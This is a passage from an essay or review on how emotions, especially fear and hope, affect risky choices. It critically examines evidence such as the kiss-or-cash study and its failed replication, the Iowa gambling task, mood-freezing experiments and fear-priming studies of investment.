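This would help explain why people react more strongly to some changes in probability than to others of the same size. An increase in risk from 49% to 50% seems trivial, but an increase from zero to 1% can cause great concern. Prospect theory describes this pattern with its weighting function, w(p), which rises steeply just above zero, flattens out in the middle and rises steeply again near certainty. On the emotional account, the first steep rise occurs because people start to worry about a danger that did not concern them before. Further increases in probability add little worry.

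Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat found an example in 1987, when they asked people what they would pay for a safer insect spray. People offered considerably more to reduce the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 to 5 in 10,000. The second reduction is twice as large, but buyers can stop worrying only when the risk is zero.

The same curve might explain why many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In expected utility theory, a courier with good reason to insure the van should refuse any lottery ticket that costs more than its average payout. Prospect theory allows both purchases because people overweight small probabilities. Suppose a $2 ticket gives a 1-in-10-million chance of $10 million, for an average payout of $1. A buyer who weights that chance at one in a million, and counts every dollar equally, values the ticket at $10. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest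 that hope inflates the weight people give to winning the jackpot, and fear inflates the weight they give to the van being stolen.

But hope could lead people to buy lottery tickets without distorting how they weigh probabilities. People often prefer to wait for the result of a gamble that offers a small chance of winning, apparently because they enjoy looking forward to it. If $2 buys a week of pleasant daydreams, a consequentialist can count the daydreams as part of what the buyer gets. The probability-weighting curve may also have causes other than emotion. People misvalue fixed sums of money in a similar pattern when experimenters split them up to look like lotteries, even though no chance is involved. This suggests that some of the curve comes from mistakes in complicated arithmetic. To support the emotional account, researchers need to show that the curve gets flatter when the outcome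 arouses stronger feelings.

### Waiting for a shock

The earliest evidence comes from experiments in which people watched a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. The researchers told them the probability of a shock and measured their heart rate and sweating. In a 1969 study, stronger shocks produced more arousal. In four others, published between 1971 and 1975, the probability of a shock did not affect arousal unless it was zero. In one of these, people's hearts responded the same way to a 50% chance of a shock as to a certain one.

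This is what the hypothesis predicts, but a racing heart isn't a direct measure of fear. Someone who may get a shock in a few seconds has good reason to brace for it at either probability. Participants also made no choices in the experiments, so the results can't show that people who feel equally afraid of two risks will treat them as equally serious.

Weber and Hsee's data were closer to a comparison of feelings with decisions. They asked people how much they would pay at most for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The probabilities of gains and losses had a statistically significant effect on the prices (F = 4.64) but not on worry (F = 1.69).

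I don't think this shows much. F compares the size of an effect with the noise in the data, and here it had to reach about 3.84 to be significant. With more than 6,600 observations, even a small effect should easily pass that threshold, but the effect on prices barely did. The two F values are also probably too close to show that probability mattered more for prices than for worry.

### Seven dollars to avoid a 1% chance

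Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested the emotional account more directly. They proposed that the weighting curve is flatter in the middle, and steeper at the ends, for "affect-rich" outcomes, which arouse strong feelings, than for "affect-poor" ones. In one study, people gave the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful shock:

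| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, so people who pay $1 to avoid it are overweighting a small probability by a factor of five. They overweight it much more when the risk is a shock. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, but people would pay $7. A 99-fold increase in probability raised the price they would pay by less than half.

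People would also pay more to avoid the shock than to avoid losing the money when the probability was 1%, but less when it was 99%. Prospect theory can't explain this reversal if it uses the same probability-weighting curve for both outcomes, because the same weight would then multiply both at any given probability, and the worse outcome should remain worse.

Rottenstreich and Hsee found a similar difference for prizes. The chance of getting the prize strongly affected how much students valued a $500 tuition discount, but it had less effect on how much they valued a $500 coupon towards a dream trip to Paris and Rome.

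### A kiss or $50

In their best-known study, Rottenstreich and Hsee had 40 people choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50 in cash. Half were asked to imagine that they would certainly get their choice, and half that they would have a 1% chance of getting it.

Suppose someone values the cash at 50 and the kiss at 40. If both are certain, this person takes the cash. Now suppose that a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.05 for the cash but 0.10 for the more exciting kiss. The cash scores 2.5 and the kiss scores 4, so the person prefers the chance of a kiss. More people should therefore choose the kiss when both prizes are unlikely than when both are certain.

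That is what happened. Seven of the 20 people chose the kiss when it was certain, compared with 14 of 20 when the chance of getting it was 1%. The standardised effect size was 0.74, which is large, but its 95% confidence interval ran from just above zero to 1.74.

The result did not replicate in a much larger study. In *Many Labs 2*, a registered report, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 published psychology findings. Of the 7,218 people who chose between the kiss and the cash, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The effect was very small and in the opposite direction to the prediction (effect size −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03). The interval rules out even a slight effect in the predicted direction.

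People split almost evenly when both prizes were certain, so many of them were presumably close to indifferent. Even if a film star's kiss excites people less than it did in 2001, or less in some of the countries where Klein and colleagues collected data, a modest difference in weighting should still have changed their choices.

Klein and colleagues repeated only this study, not the one with the tuition discount and the trip or the one with the $20 loss and the shock. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the article. The failed replication therefore counts directly against the claim about hope, but the result about prices for avoiding a shock remains largely untested.

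An earlier experiment with real shocks gives some reason to doubt those prices. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) put 37 people in a brain scanner with electrodes on their left foot. They first found the strongest shock each person could bear and kept all later shocks below it. Participants then made 60 choices, such as whether to take a one-in-six chance of a strong shock or a one-in-three chance of a milder one.

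Berns and colleagues estimated how curved each person's weighting function was, using a parameter that equals 1 when people weight probabilities accurately and falls as the curve becomes more distorted. The median was 0.685, close to the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman had obtained for hypothetical losses of money, so the shocks do not seem to have made the curve flatter.

This is better evidence about fear than a choice involving an imaginary kiss, but it isn't decisive. The lowest probability was one in six, whereas the strangest price in the 2001 study was for a 1% chance. Participants had also completed 120 practice trials, many ending in a shock, before they made any choices. By then they may have been less afraid and had a better sense of what a one-in-three chance was like.

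### Could the outcomes just be hard to price?

In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), McGraw, Shafir and Todorov offered an explanation for insensitivity to probability that doesn't require strong feelings. A 10% chance of $50 is easy to value because people can multiply the numbers and get $5, but there is no obvious way to take 10% of a kiss. People may therefore settle on a rough value for the kiss and adjust it too little for the probability, even if they feel little about it. This would explain why people are less sensitive to probability for many kinds of non-monetary outcomes, including dull ones.

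In one of their experiments, people who first decided how much an item was worth in money then responded to probability as much as they did for a cash prize. This supports the explanation well, although the items were ordinary consumer goods that few people would feel strongly about. The explanation accounts less well for the result with the trip to Paris and Rome, since the coupon and the tuition discount both had a stated value of $500.

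### The affect gap

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) compared the same people's choices about emotional outcomes and about money. Students first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect. They then chose between pairs of drugs with different risks of side effects, and between pairs of monetary gambles that replaced each side effect with the price that student had put on avoiding it.

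For example, a student might pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. At these prices, the average losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the second drug is better. A student who ignores the probabilities and just avoids the worse outcome, a rule decision theorists call minimax, will choose the first.

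If the prices captured everything that mattered, students should have made the same choices in both versions. In the first study, 40 students reversed their choices 46% of the time. Pachur and colleagues call this difference the affect gap. Some reversals would happen anyway because people are inconsistent, but these had a pattern. Minimax best described the choices of 5% of students when they chose between monetary losses and 45% when they chose between side effects.

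A third study, with 96 students, hid the probabilities and outcomes behind boxes on a screen and recorded which boxes the students clicked. In each monetary problem, students looked at outcomes 5.58 times and at probabilities 5.53 times on average. In each side-effect problem, they looked at outcomes 4.46 times and at probabilities 4.00 times on average. Pachur and colleagues suggest that affect draws attention to outcomes.

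Attention seems to shift only slightly away from probabilities when the outcomes are side effects. Probabilities received about half of the clicks in the monetary problems and 47% in the problems with side effects. Minimax, a rule that ignores probabilities, best described 76% of the students in the side-effect problems, but people who ignored probabilities would have had no reason to open the probability boxes four times. The students may have looked at the probabilities and then given them little weight.

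Another study used pleasant outcomes, such as a sea view or a massage at a hotel. Students again reversed many of their choices, and more of them pursued the best prize. But when Pachur and colleagues fitted weighting curves to the choices, the curve for hotel amenities was no flatter than the one for money. Like the replication of the kiss study, this suggests that the emotional account explains choices involving hope less well than those involving fear.

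### Flatter curves or no probabilities at all?

In a follow-up with 82 people, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, asked whether strong feelings distort the weights people give to probabilities or lead people to ignore probabilities altogether. Each person made 44 choices about side effects and 44 about money, enough for the researchers to fit a separate curve to each person's choices:

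w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ is sensitivity to probability, and a lower value makes the curve flatter in the middle. δ sets the height of the curve, and a higher value means that people are more averse to risking a loss. Among people who saw the side effects without prices, the average γ was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, while δ was 1.72 and 5.58. Those averages give the following weights:

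| Stated probability | Weight for a monetary loss | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The weight rises about sixfold for money between probabilities of 1% and 99%, but less than twofold for side effects. The curve for side effects resembles the prices people gave for avoiding a shock. Its flatter shape explains part of the difference at 1%, but its greater height explains more. This fits Rottenstreich and Suzanne Shu's suggestion that dread makes a bad outcome count for more at every probability. But people varied widely, so the averages don't describe a typical person very well.

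When these people chose between side effects, minimax, a rule that ignores probabilities altogether, best described 31% of them, and prospect theory best described 29%. Neither model adequately described the other 40%. Strong feelings may lead some people to neglect probability, but there is little sign that most people respond this way.

Suter and colleagues also tested McGraw's explanation by showing half of the participants their own prices next to the side effects, as in "fever (15 francs)", so that they no longer had to work them out. If people had struggled only because side effects have no numbers attached, this should have narrowed the gap. It made no detectable difference, although participants could have ignored the prices.

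A more serious problem is that the prices may not reflect how bad the side effects are to the students. In the first study by Pachur and colleagues, the median student would pay 50 francs to avoid memory loss and 10 to avoid fatigue. Few people would consider memory loss only five times as bad as fatigue. Suppose a student accepts a 50% chance of fatigue rather than a 5% chance of memory loss. Based on the prices, she has made a mistake, because the average loss is 5 francs for the fatigue option and 2.50 francs for the memory loss option. But if memory loss is 50 times as bad for her, she has chosen sensibly and taken full account of the probabilities.

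Pachur and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the prices with ratings of how upsetting each side effect would be. This doesn't solve the problem, because memory loss scored 9.5 out of 10 and fatigue 4.1, which makes the difference look even smaller. The version of prospect theory in both papers can't correct for this either, since it doesn't allow an outcome's badness to rise faster than its price.

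In one analysis that avoids this difficulty, Suter and colleagues looked only at the gambles for money and compared losses that people rated as more upsetting with losses they rated as less upsetting. Sensitivity to probability, γ, was 0.23 for the more upsetting losses and 0.42 for the less upsetting ones. No one had to put a price on a side effect, and both kinds of loss were equally easy to multiply by a probability. However, the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so the size of the stakes alone might explain the difference.

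*Beyond Lotteries*, a newer paper that draws on four datasets with 240 people in total, proposes two changes that build feelings into prospect theory for non-monetary choices. The first uses ratings of feelings instead of prices to measure an outcome's value. The second makes the weighting curve depend on how much affect a particular choice arouses, so researchers can test Rottenstreich and Hsee's idea choice by choice, without having to sort outcomes into affect-rich and affect-poor.

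Whether people distort small probabilities or neglect them matters to anyone who has to explain a frightening risk. Pachur and colleagues point out that if a patient gives too much weight to a 1% chance of a dreadful side effect, drawing less attention to that number might help. If she has hardly considered the number, a doctor should make it more prominent, perhaps with a picture of 100 people in which only one is coloured in.

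## Do felt emotions cause risky choices, or only accompany them?

People who worry about a danger usually take more care to avoid it. This fits the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, according to which worry makes people careful. But someone who thinks a danger is serious has reason both to worry and to take care, so the two would go together even if worry had no effect on behavior.

Imagine 100 households beside a river. Fifty expect a flood this year, and each of these has an 80% chance of being worried and, independently, an 80% chance of buying sandbags. For the fifty that don't expect a flood, both chances are 20%. Worry has no effect on the decision to buy, yet 68% of the worried households buy sandbags, compared with 32% of the households that aren't worried.

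A researcher might try to remove the effect of beliefs by asking people whether they expect a flood and comparing only those who say yes. This works if the survey measures beliefs perfectly. But suppose it misclassifies one household in five. Among the households it records as expecting a flood, 76% of the worried ones buy sandbags, compared with 50% of the rest. Worry still predicts what people buy, because the worried households in this group are more likely to really expect a flood.

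### Sweating before a bad card

A card game seemed to offer better evidence, because players' bodies appeared to react to a bad choice before the players knew it was bad. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced the game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, in 1994.

The player receives $2,000 in play money and sits in front of four decks of cards. She turns over one card at a time from any deck she likes and tries to win as much as she can. She doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card wins her something, but some cards also carry a fine:

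| Deck | Win on each card | Fines in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Healthy players tried them, incurred some heavy fines and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, kept returning to A and B even as they ran out of money.

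The researchers also measured how much players sweated. After playing for a while, healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they did sweat when they won or lost.

Damasio explained this with his somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). A heavy fine produces an unpleasant bodily reaction, which the player's brain associates with the deck. When she thinks of choosing that deck again, she has a faint version of the reaction, which steers her away. The patients can't reproduce the reaction, so they have to rely on reasoning alone, and do badly.

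In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues interrupted ten healthy people and six patients after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt. Before the healthy players could say that anything was wrong with the bad decks, they started to sweat when they were about to choose from them, and started to avoid them. Seven eventually worked out which decks were bad. The other three never did, but still chose well. Three of the patients also worked it out, but kept choosing badly.

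Those three patients matter more to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis than the players who sweated early. They recognised a danger but apparently felt no alarm, and they took the risk, which is the reverse of what happened with the woman who drives to the wedding. If they took the risk because they felt no alarm, then feelings influence choices rather than only accompany them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim about healthy players in 2004. They suspected that vague questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" had failed to draw out what players knew. When they asked 20 players detailed questions about each deck, the players identified the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Players who chose well could nearly always give estimates of the decks' results that were good enough to explain their choices. The players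 may therefore have sweated because they already knew a deck was bad.

Bechara and Damasio replied that the somatic marker hypothesis had never required players to be ignorant, since a bodily reaction could help people act on what they consciously know. That is a fair reading of the theory, and it fits the three patients. But it gives up the most useful feature of the 1997 experiment, which is that knowledge can't have caused the sweating if the sweating came first. If the two arrive together, knowledge could have caused both the sweating and the choice, which is also the problem with the worry in the households by the river.

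Later experiments also suggested other explanations for the sweating and the patients' choices. In 2002 Ian Tomb and his colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and fines. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but sweated more before choosing them than before choosing the bad ones. Sweating therefore seems to have reflected the size of the stakes, not a warning to stay away. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins, and found that patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble abandoning a choice that had once paid off, a learning problem that need not involve a lack of fear.

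### Acting in order to feel better

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007), in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, developed the most thorough alternative to the idea that feelings drive choices. They argue that conscious emotion evolved mainly to help people learn from their actions, and that it only occasionally causes behaviour directly.

Suppose a man forgets a friend's birthday and feels guilty. The guilt makes him think about what went wrong and leads him to adopt a rule, such as checking his calendar every Sunday. It also leaves a trace in memory. The next time he is about to skip the calendar, he feels a twinge of unease and expects to feel guilty later, so he checks. His guilt has changed his behaviour through learning and anticipation, and he doesn't have to be feeling guilty when he acts.

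Baumeister and colleagues distinguish conscious emotions from such twinges, which they call automatic affect. A twinge arises in perhaps a tenth of a second and is little more than a sense that something is good or bad. Conscious fear takes longer, because a person has to appraise the danger, become physically aroused and recognise the arousal as fear. Like Zajonc's rabbit, a person who meets a tiger has to run before then. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that fear arrives when the person is already running, helps them run faster, and helps them learn to avoid the place where they met the tiger.

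Loewenstein and colleagues had written that the psychological literature gave ample support to the idea that emotions directly and powerfully influence behaviour. Baumeister and colleagues reply that the evidence cited for this "was neither extensive nor convincing". They also note that a 1996 review of emotion research by Schwarz and Clore spent half a page out of 27 on effects on behaviour, because researchers had mostly studied effects on thought.

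Their best evidence comes from experiments on "mood freezing". Sad people are usually more helpful than people in a neutral mood. In 1984 Gloria Manucia and her colleagues gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for about an hour. Sad participants who thought their mood could change helped the most, and those who thought it couldn't helped the least. The sad participants seem to have helped in order to cheer themselves up, rather than simply because they were sad.

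Other researchers found the same pattern with different emotions. Distressed people ate more cookies unless an experimenter had told them that eating would not improve their mood. Insulted people became more aggressive unless they believed a pill had kept their mood from changing.

The wedding guest might be doing something similar. She feels dread as she looks at the booking page, and she knows that closing the page and planning the drive will relieve it. On this account she is acting for the sake of a feeling she expects to have, which is much closer to the consequentialist view than if dread overrode her judgement. An experimenter could test this by persuading her that her dread will last all day whatever she does. If she cancels flights to get relief, she should then be more willing to book one.

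But mood freezing doesn't show that present feelings are irrelevant. When a sad person helps in order to feel better, the sadness is still a cause of the helping, because without it the person wouldn't have needed to feel better. It just works through an expectation about the future. Baumeister and colleagues deny that emotion alone is enough to explain most behaviour, but risk-as-feelings requires only that emotion be one of the causes.

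Scarantino (2017), in *Do Emotions Cause Actions, and If So How?*, rejects the argument that fear comes too late to cause flight. That argument works only if an emotion is the conscious feeling at the end of the process, and Scarantino thinks this definition leaves too much unexplained. A quick sense that something is bad should make people avoid it, yet an insult makes people want to attack. That impulse is already specific to anger, so something more than a general dislike must have produced it. Frightened and ashamed people both want to get away, but frightened people want to be safe and ashamed people want to hide.

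The argument that emotions arise too slowly to cause behaviour is a weak objection to risk-as-feelings. People usually take longer than a tenth of a second to buy insurance or book a flight, and Baumeister and colleagues accept that fear can build up and influence behaviour during a long episode.

Baumeister and colleagues also argue that people often have emotions without acting on them, as when they sit through a horror film, and that the same emotion can lead to quite different actions. They quote Schwarz and Clore's observation that we can't predict from someone's fear alone whether they will sell their shares, listen to the weather forecast or start running. But a cause often doesn't produce its effect. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never develop it. *On emotion specificity in decision making* disagrees with Baumeister and colleagues. It treats emotions as motivational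 processes with stable and quite predictable consequences, once researchers distinguish one emotion from another.

Much of this disagreement is about what emotions are for. Baumeister and colleagues reason that natural selection would have removed emotions if their main effect were to make people act foolishly. They may be right, but emotions could still often cause foolish choices as a side effect. For example, a system that evolved to teach people about danger could also stop some of them from boarding safe planes. Baumeister and colleagues give a very similar example when they discuss how emotion impairs decisions.

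### Feelings now or feelings later?

In 2016 Nathan DeWall, Baumeister and two colleagues compared the two theories in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. They counted how often emotion statistically accounted for people's social behaviour and judgements, and found that currently felt emotion did so much less often than anticipated emotion. This favours the feedback theory, but counting positive results is a crude method, because a small study will usually miss a modest effect. Researchers who measure anticipated emotion also typically ask how people would feel about the very action being studied, which ties the measure to that action much more closely than a general question about mood does.

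Lench, Flores and Bench (2011), in *Discrete Emotions Predict Changes in Cognition, Judgment, Experience, Behavior, and Physiology*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about current emotion. They combined 687 studies that induced happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, and found moderate differences between the emotions, including in behaviour. These studies provide better evidence of causation than surveys do, because the experimenters assigned the emotions. But making someone anxious also gives them anxious thoughts, and may give them a reason to seek relief, so Baumeister and colleagues could accept nearly all of these results.

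Few studies of risk have measured, in the same people, both the feelings they have while deciding and the feelings they expect to have afterwards. In one that did, Thomas Schlösser, David Dunning and Detlef Fetchenhauer found in 2013 that feelings while deciding helped to predict whether people would take a risk, even after the researchers controlled for expected feelings. This is hard to explain if emotion influences risky choices almost entirely through the feelings people expect to have.

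*How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* compared these two possibilities in choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of the amounts on offer on people's choices passed through their emotions.

A larger sure gain made people less inclined to gamble. The indirect effect through anticipatory emotions, felt at the time of choosing, was −0.04, and the indirect effect through anticipated emotions was −0.02. For sure losses, the figures were 0.02 and 0.01. Anticipatory emotions also mediated part of the effect of the gamble's payoffs, but anticipated emotions about winning did not detectably do so when the gamble was for a gain (0.00, p = 0.60).

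On these figures, present feelings matter at least as much as expected ones. But the researchers varied the amounts of money, not the emotions. Someone who thinks $50 is a good offer will feel pleased with it and also accept it, so the analysis would show the offer affecting the choice through pleasure even if pleasure had no influence. The analysis can compare two explanations based on feelings, but it can't rule out that people's assessments of the offers explain both their feelings and their choices.

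### Making people afraid

To rule out the possibility that fear only accompanies a choice, an experimenter has to change people's fear without changing the risk. This is hard with integral fear, because almost anything that makes a gamble more frightening also gives people a reason to think worse of it. Most experimenters therefore use incidental fear, for example by showing people a frightening film before offering them a gamble.

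Wake, Wormwood and Satpute's 2020 meta-analysis of fear covered 68 independent samples and 9,544 people. More fear was associated with less risk taking and higher estimates of risk. The average correlation was 0.22, equivalent to a standardised effect size of about 0.45, which is close to medium. Results varied widely, and the relationship was stronger when something tangible such as money was at stake and among people with clinical anxiety.

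The 0.22 figure probably overstates how much fear changes what people do. The meta-analysis includes studies that only measured how fearful people already were, and those studies have the problem described at the start of this section. It also combines risky choices with estimates of risk. Fear could raise those estimates, as work by Johnson and Tversky and by Gasper and Clore suggests, but have little separate effect on choices.

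A prominent 2015 experiment on financial professionals seemed to show such an effect on choices. Alain Cohn and his colleagues used priming, in which a task brings certain thoughts to mind before an apparently separate decision. They had the professionals imagine either a stock market crash or a boom and then decide how much money to put into a risky investment. Those who imagined the crash were more fearful and invested less, with an effect size of 0.42. The researchers proposed that fear makes investors cautious in a falling market, which would push prices down further.

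Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, tested the idea on a wider population in four online experiments with 1,939 people. After the prime, participants rated their fear from 0 to 6 and how they felt in general from −4 to 4. They then received a notional $200, worth up to a few dollars in real money, and chose how much to invest. They had a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times their investment, and otherwise lost it. In another version of the task, they didn't know the odds.

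The first experiment copied the crash and boom scenarios but barely affected anyone's emotions. Most participants weren't professional investors, and an imaginary crash may have meant little to them. Alempaki and colleagues therefore tried other primes. In the second experiment, which they ran twice, people listed the ways in which a crash or boom would affect their own lives. In the third, they described a time when they had lost or won money. In the fourth, they memorised words from a story that associated risk with either loss or excitement. The table compares people who received the negative prime with those who received the positive one:

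| Experiment | Difference in fear | Difference in general feeling | Difference in share invested (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Crash or boom | −0.09 | −0.26 | −4.9 |
| 2: Crash or boom in one's own life, first run | **0.77** | **−1.64** | 2.5 |
| 2: The same, second run | **0.49** | **−1.07** | −0.2 |
| 3: Memory of losing or winning | **0.72** | **−2.31** | −3.1 |
| 4: Story about risk | −0.02 | 0.26 | −1.8 |

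Only the differences in bold are statistically significant. In experiments 2 and 3, people who received the negative prime were more afraid, but they didn't invest significantly less. More fearful people also invested about as much as less fearful ones. When Alempaki and colleagues combined their results with those of Cohn's team and a study of students that had also found no effect, the average effect size was 0.08 when people knew the odds (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.20) and 0.03 when they didn't (−0.05 to 0.12).

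They did find that people who felt better in general invested more in experiments 2 and 3, by roughly one to two percentage points for each step on the nine-point scale. They suggest that emotion may affect risk taking through general feeling, not fear. The rest of their data only partly supports this. In experiment 3, the negative prime lowered general feeling by 2.3 steps, and investment fell by about as much as the relationship predicts, though the fall wasn't significant. In the first run of experiment 2, the prime lowered general feeling by 1.6 steps, but investment rose slightly. Cheerful people may also invest more for reasons unrelated to how they feel that day, such as having more money.

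Some experiments have even found that fear or distress makes people take more risks. In *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior*, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) used photographs to induce one of five emotions in students, who then played a game in which they pumped up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points but might burst the balloon and lose them. Students shown frightening or sad pictures took more risks than those shown pictures meant to cause anger or disgust. Matsumoto and Wilson suggest that fear and sadness both make people want to recover from a threat or a loss, and that a gamble offers a way to do so.

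Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework predicts the opposite order for fear and anger, but the balloon experiment is weak evidence against it. The main comparison combined fear with sadness and anger with disgust, so it doesn't test fear against anger. The first study had 236 students in six groups, after Matsumoto and Wilson excluded 75 who took more than an hour. The effect also disappeared when the game involved less uncertainty.

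Karen Leith and Baumeister had reported a similar result in 1996. People in agitated bad moods favoured long shots with a large prize, even one with a 98% chance of a bad outcome. They seemed to focus on the best possible result, perhaps because only a big win would make them feel better. Angry people stopped favouring long shots when they had to spend half a minute listing each option's advantages and disadvantages. These findings fit the feedback theory's view that people act to repair a bad mood. They also partly fit risk-as-feelings, since upset people paid attention to outcomes and neglected probabilities. But if distress sometimes increases risk taking, fear can't simply reduce it.

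### How much can mild fear tell us?

The average effect of mild, incidental fear on small gambles looks close to zero. The combined estimate of 0.08 is less than a fifth of the effect Cohn's team found in professionals, and its confidence interval extends only to 0.20. Professionals may react differently because a crash threatens their livelihoods, or the original effect may have been exaggerated, and one study of professionals isn't enough to tell which.

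The experiments by Alempaki and colleagues can rule out a large effect of slight unease on investment, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of strong fear. In the three comparisons where the researchers managed to frighten people, fear rose by an average of only about two thirds of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. The average effect on investment, giving more weight to the more precise results, was a fall of about half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 2.6. If fear alone caused these changes and each extra point of fear had the same effect, going from no fear to the top of the scale could change investment by anything from a fall of about 31 percentage points to a rise of about 23.

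Stronger methods have given inconsistent results. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales showed some students a brutal scene from a horror film, then asked students about a gamble. Those who had watched the scene would accept a 27% smaller sure sum instead of the gamble, meaning they were more averse to risk. Jan Engelmann and his colleagues had people choose between gambles and sure amounts while waiting for a possible electric shock that had nothing to do with their choices. The threat of a painful shock changed activity in brain areas involved in valuing the options, but people's choices stayed much the same.

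Even the fear caused by a film or a shock is a poor substitute for fear of the risk itself. The wedding guest is afraid of the plane and can escape her fear by not getting on it. Someone waiting for a shock can't escape the fear by turning down an unrelated gamble, so such an experiment removes one of the main reasons that fear might change what people do.

Wake and colleagues found a stronger relationship among clinically anxious people, which is perhaps the closest evidence on intense fear. We would expect this result if fear has to be severe before it changes choices much. But people with anxiety disorders also tend to expect bad outcomes and find uncertainty hard to bear, so their caution may come from those beliefs and attitudes as well as from fear.

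## When do feelings inform a decision, and when do they override it?

A man who is terrified of spiders has left his coat in a room with a small spider in a sealed glass tank. He knows the spider is harmless and can't get out. He stands in the doorway for a minute, then goes home without his coat.

According to affect-as-information, fear keeps a man from entering a room because he takes it as evidence that the room is dangerous. If he decides that his fear isn't evidence of danger, he should discount it, as students in Illinois discounted their low mood when an interviewer mentioned the rain. Risk-as-feelings adds that he may dismiss his fear as evidence and still be unable to go in.

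In 2001, Loewenstein and colleagues compared their risk-as-feelings hypothesis with affect-as-information and the affect heuristic, which they saw as treating feelings mainly as information that helps people evaluate their options, though not always well.

### Three tests

Most experiments can't separate the hypotheses, because a frightened person who avoids a risk fits both. They lead to different predictions in at least three situations:

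| Situation | Affect-as-information | Risk-as-feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Someone points out that a feeling has an unrelated cause | The person discounts the feeling, so it stops affecting judgement and choice | The person's judgement may recover, but a strong feeling can still affect behaviour |
| The person says which option is best before choosing | The choice should usually match, because the feeling has already influenced the answer | The choice may go against the answer, towards the option that feels safer |
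| An unrelated feeling becomes more intense | Its influence may fall, because its cause becomes more obvious | Its influence on behaviour should grow |

In 1983, Schwarz and Clore pointed out to people the causes of their moods, but measured only their judgements. A full test would also measure behaviour. Welch could have told half the students who watched the horror film that such films make people nervous about unrelated things. If this warning had not changed how many agreed to tell the joke, fear would probably have influenced the students without serving as evidence.

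People can't always discount a feeling, even a weak one. In 1997, Piotr Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz flashed smiling or angry faces too briefly for people to notice, then asked how much they liked various Chinese characters. People liked the characters more after a smiling face, even when the researchers had given them another explanation for their feelings. Loewenstein and colleagues mention this study as an exception to the rule about discounting. The result may only show that people have to notice a feeling before they can discount it.

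A jelly bean experiment by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein comes closest to testing whether people follow their own stated assessment of the odds. They offered people a prize for drawing a red bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl held one red bean and nine white ones, and the large bowl held 100 beans, five to nine of them red. Many people drew from the large bowl. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

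These people acted against their own assessment, as risk-as-feelings predicts, but following the hunch cost them very little. If the prize is $1, choosing a 9% chance over a 10% chance costs a penny on average, and some people may have thought the more enjoyable draw was worth a penny.

The prediction about intensity builds on the difference between emotions and moods. People misattribute emotions less readily than moods because they usually know what caused an emotion (Schwarz and Clore, 2007, *Feelings and Phenomenal Experiences*). Pham (2007), in *Emotion and Rationality*, reaches the same conclusion about intense emotions in general. The prediction applies only to feelings whose cause is unrelated to the decision. If the man becomes more afraid of the spider itself, both hypotheses predict that he is more likely to stay out, since stronger fear would be stronger evidence of danger.

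In a 2005 study of sexual arousal rather than fear, Dan Ariely and Loewenstein had male participants answer questions on a laptop, either in their ordinary state or while highly aroused. Rick and Loewenstein (2008) report in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* that aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom in future, but no less likely to agree that a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws early. Arousal had changed their intentions but apparently not their beliefs about the risk.

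The result counts against the idea that feelings change choices only by changing estimates of risk. It doesn't show that the men planned to act against their better judgement, because the researchers did not ask them what they thought best. Arousal may have made sex seem more valuable, in which case the men were weighing the same risk against a larger benefit.

### Does the phobic really know?

The man at the door looks like a clear case of fear overriding judgement, and clinicians see many people like him. A defender of affect-as-information can give two replies. The first is that the spider really is causing his fear, so he has no misattributed feeling to discount. He may have learned that this fear is a poor guide, but people treat feelings as relevant by default, so he would have to correct for the fear every time.

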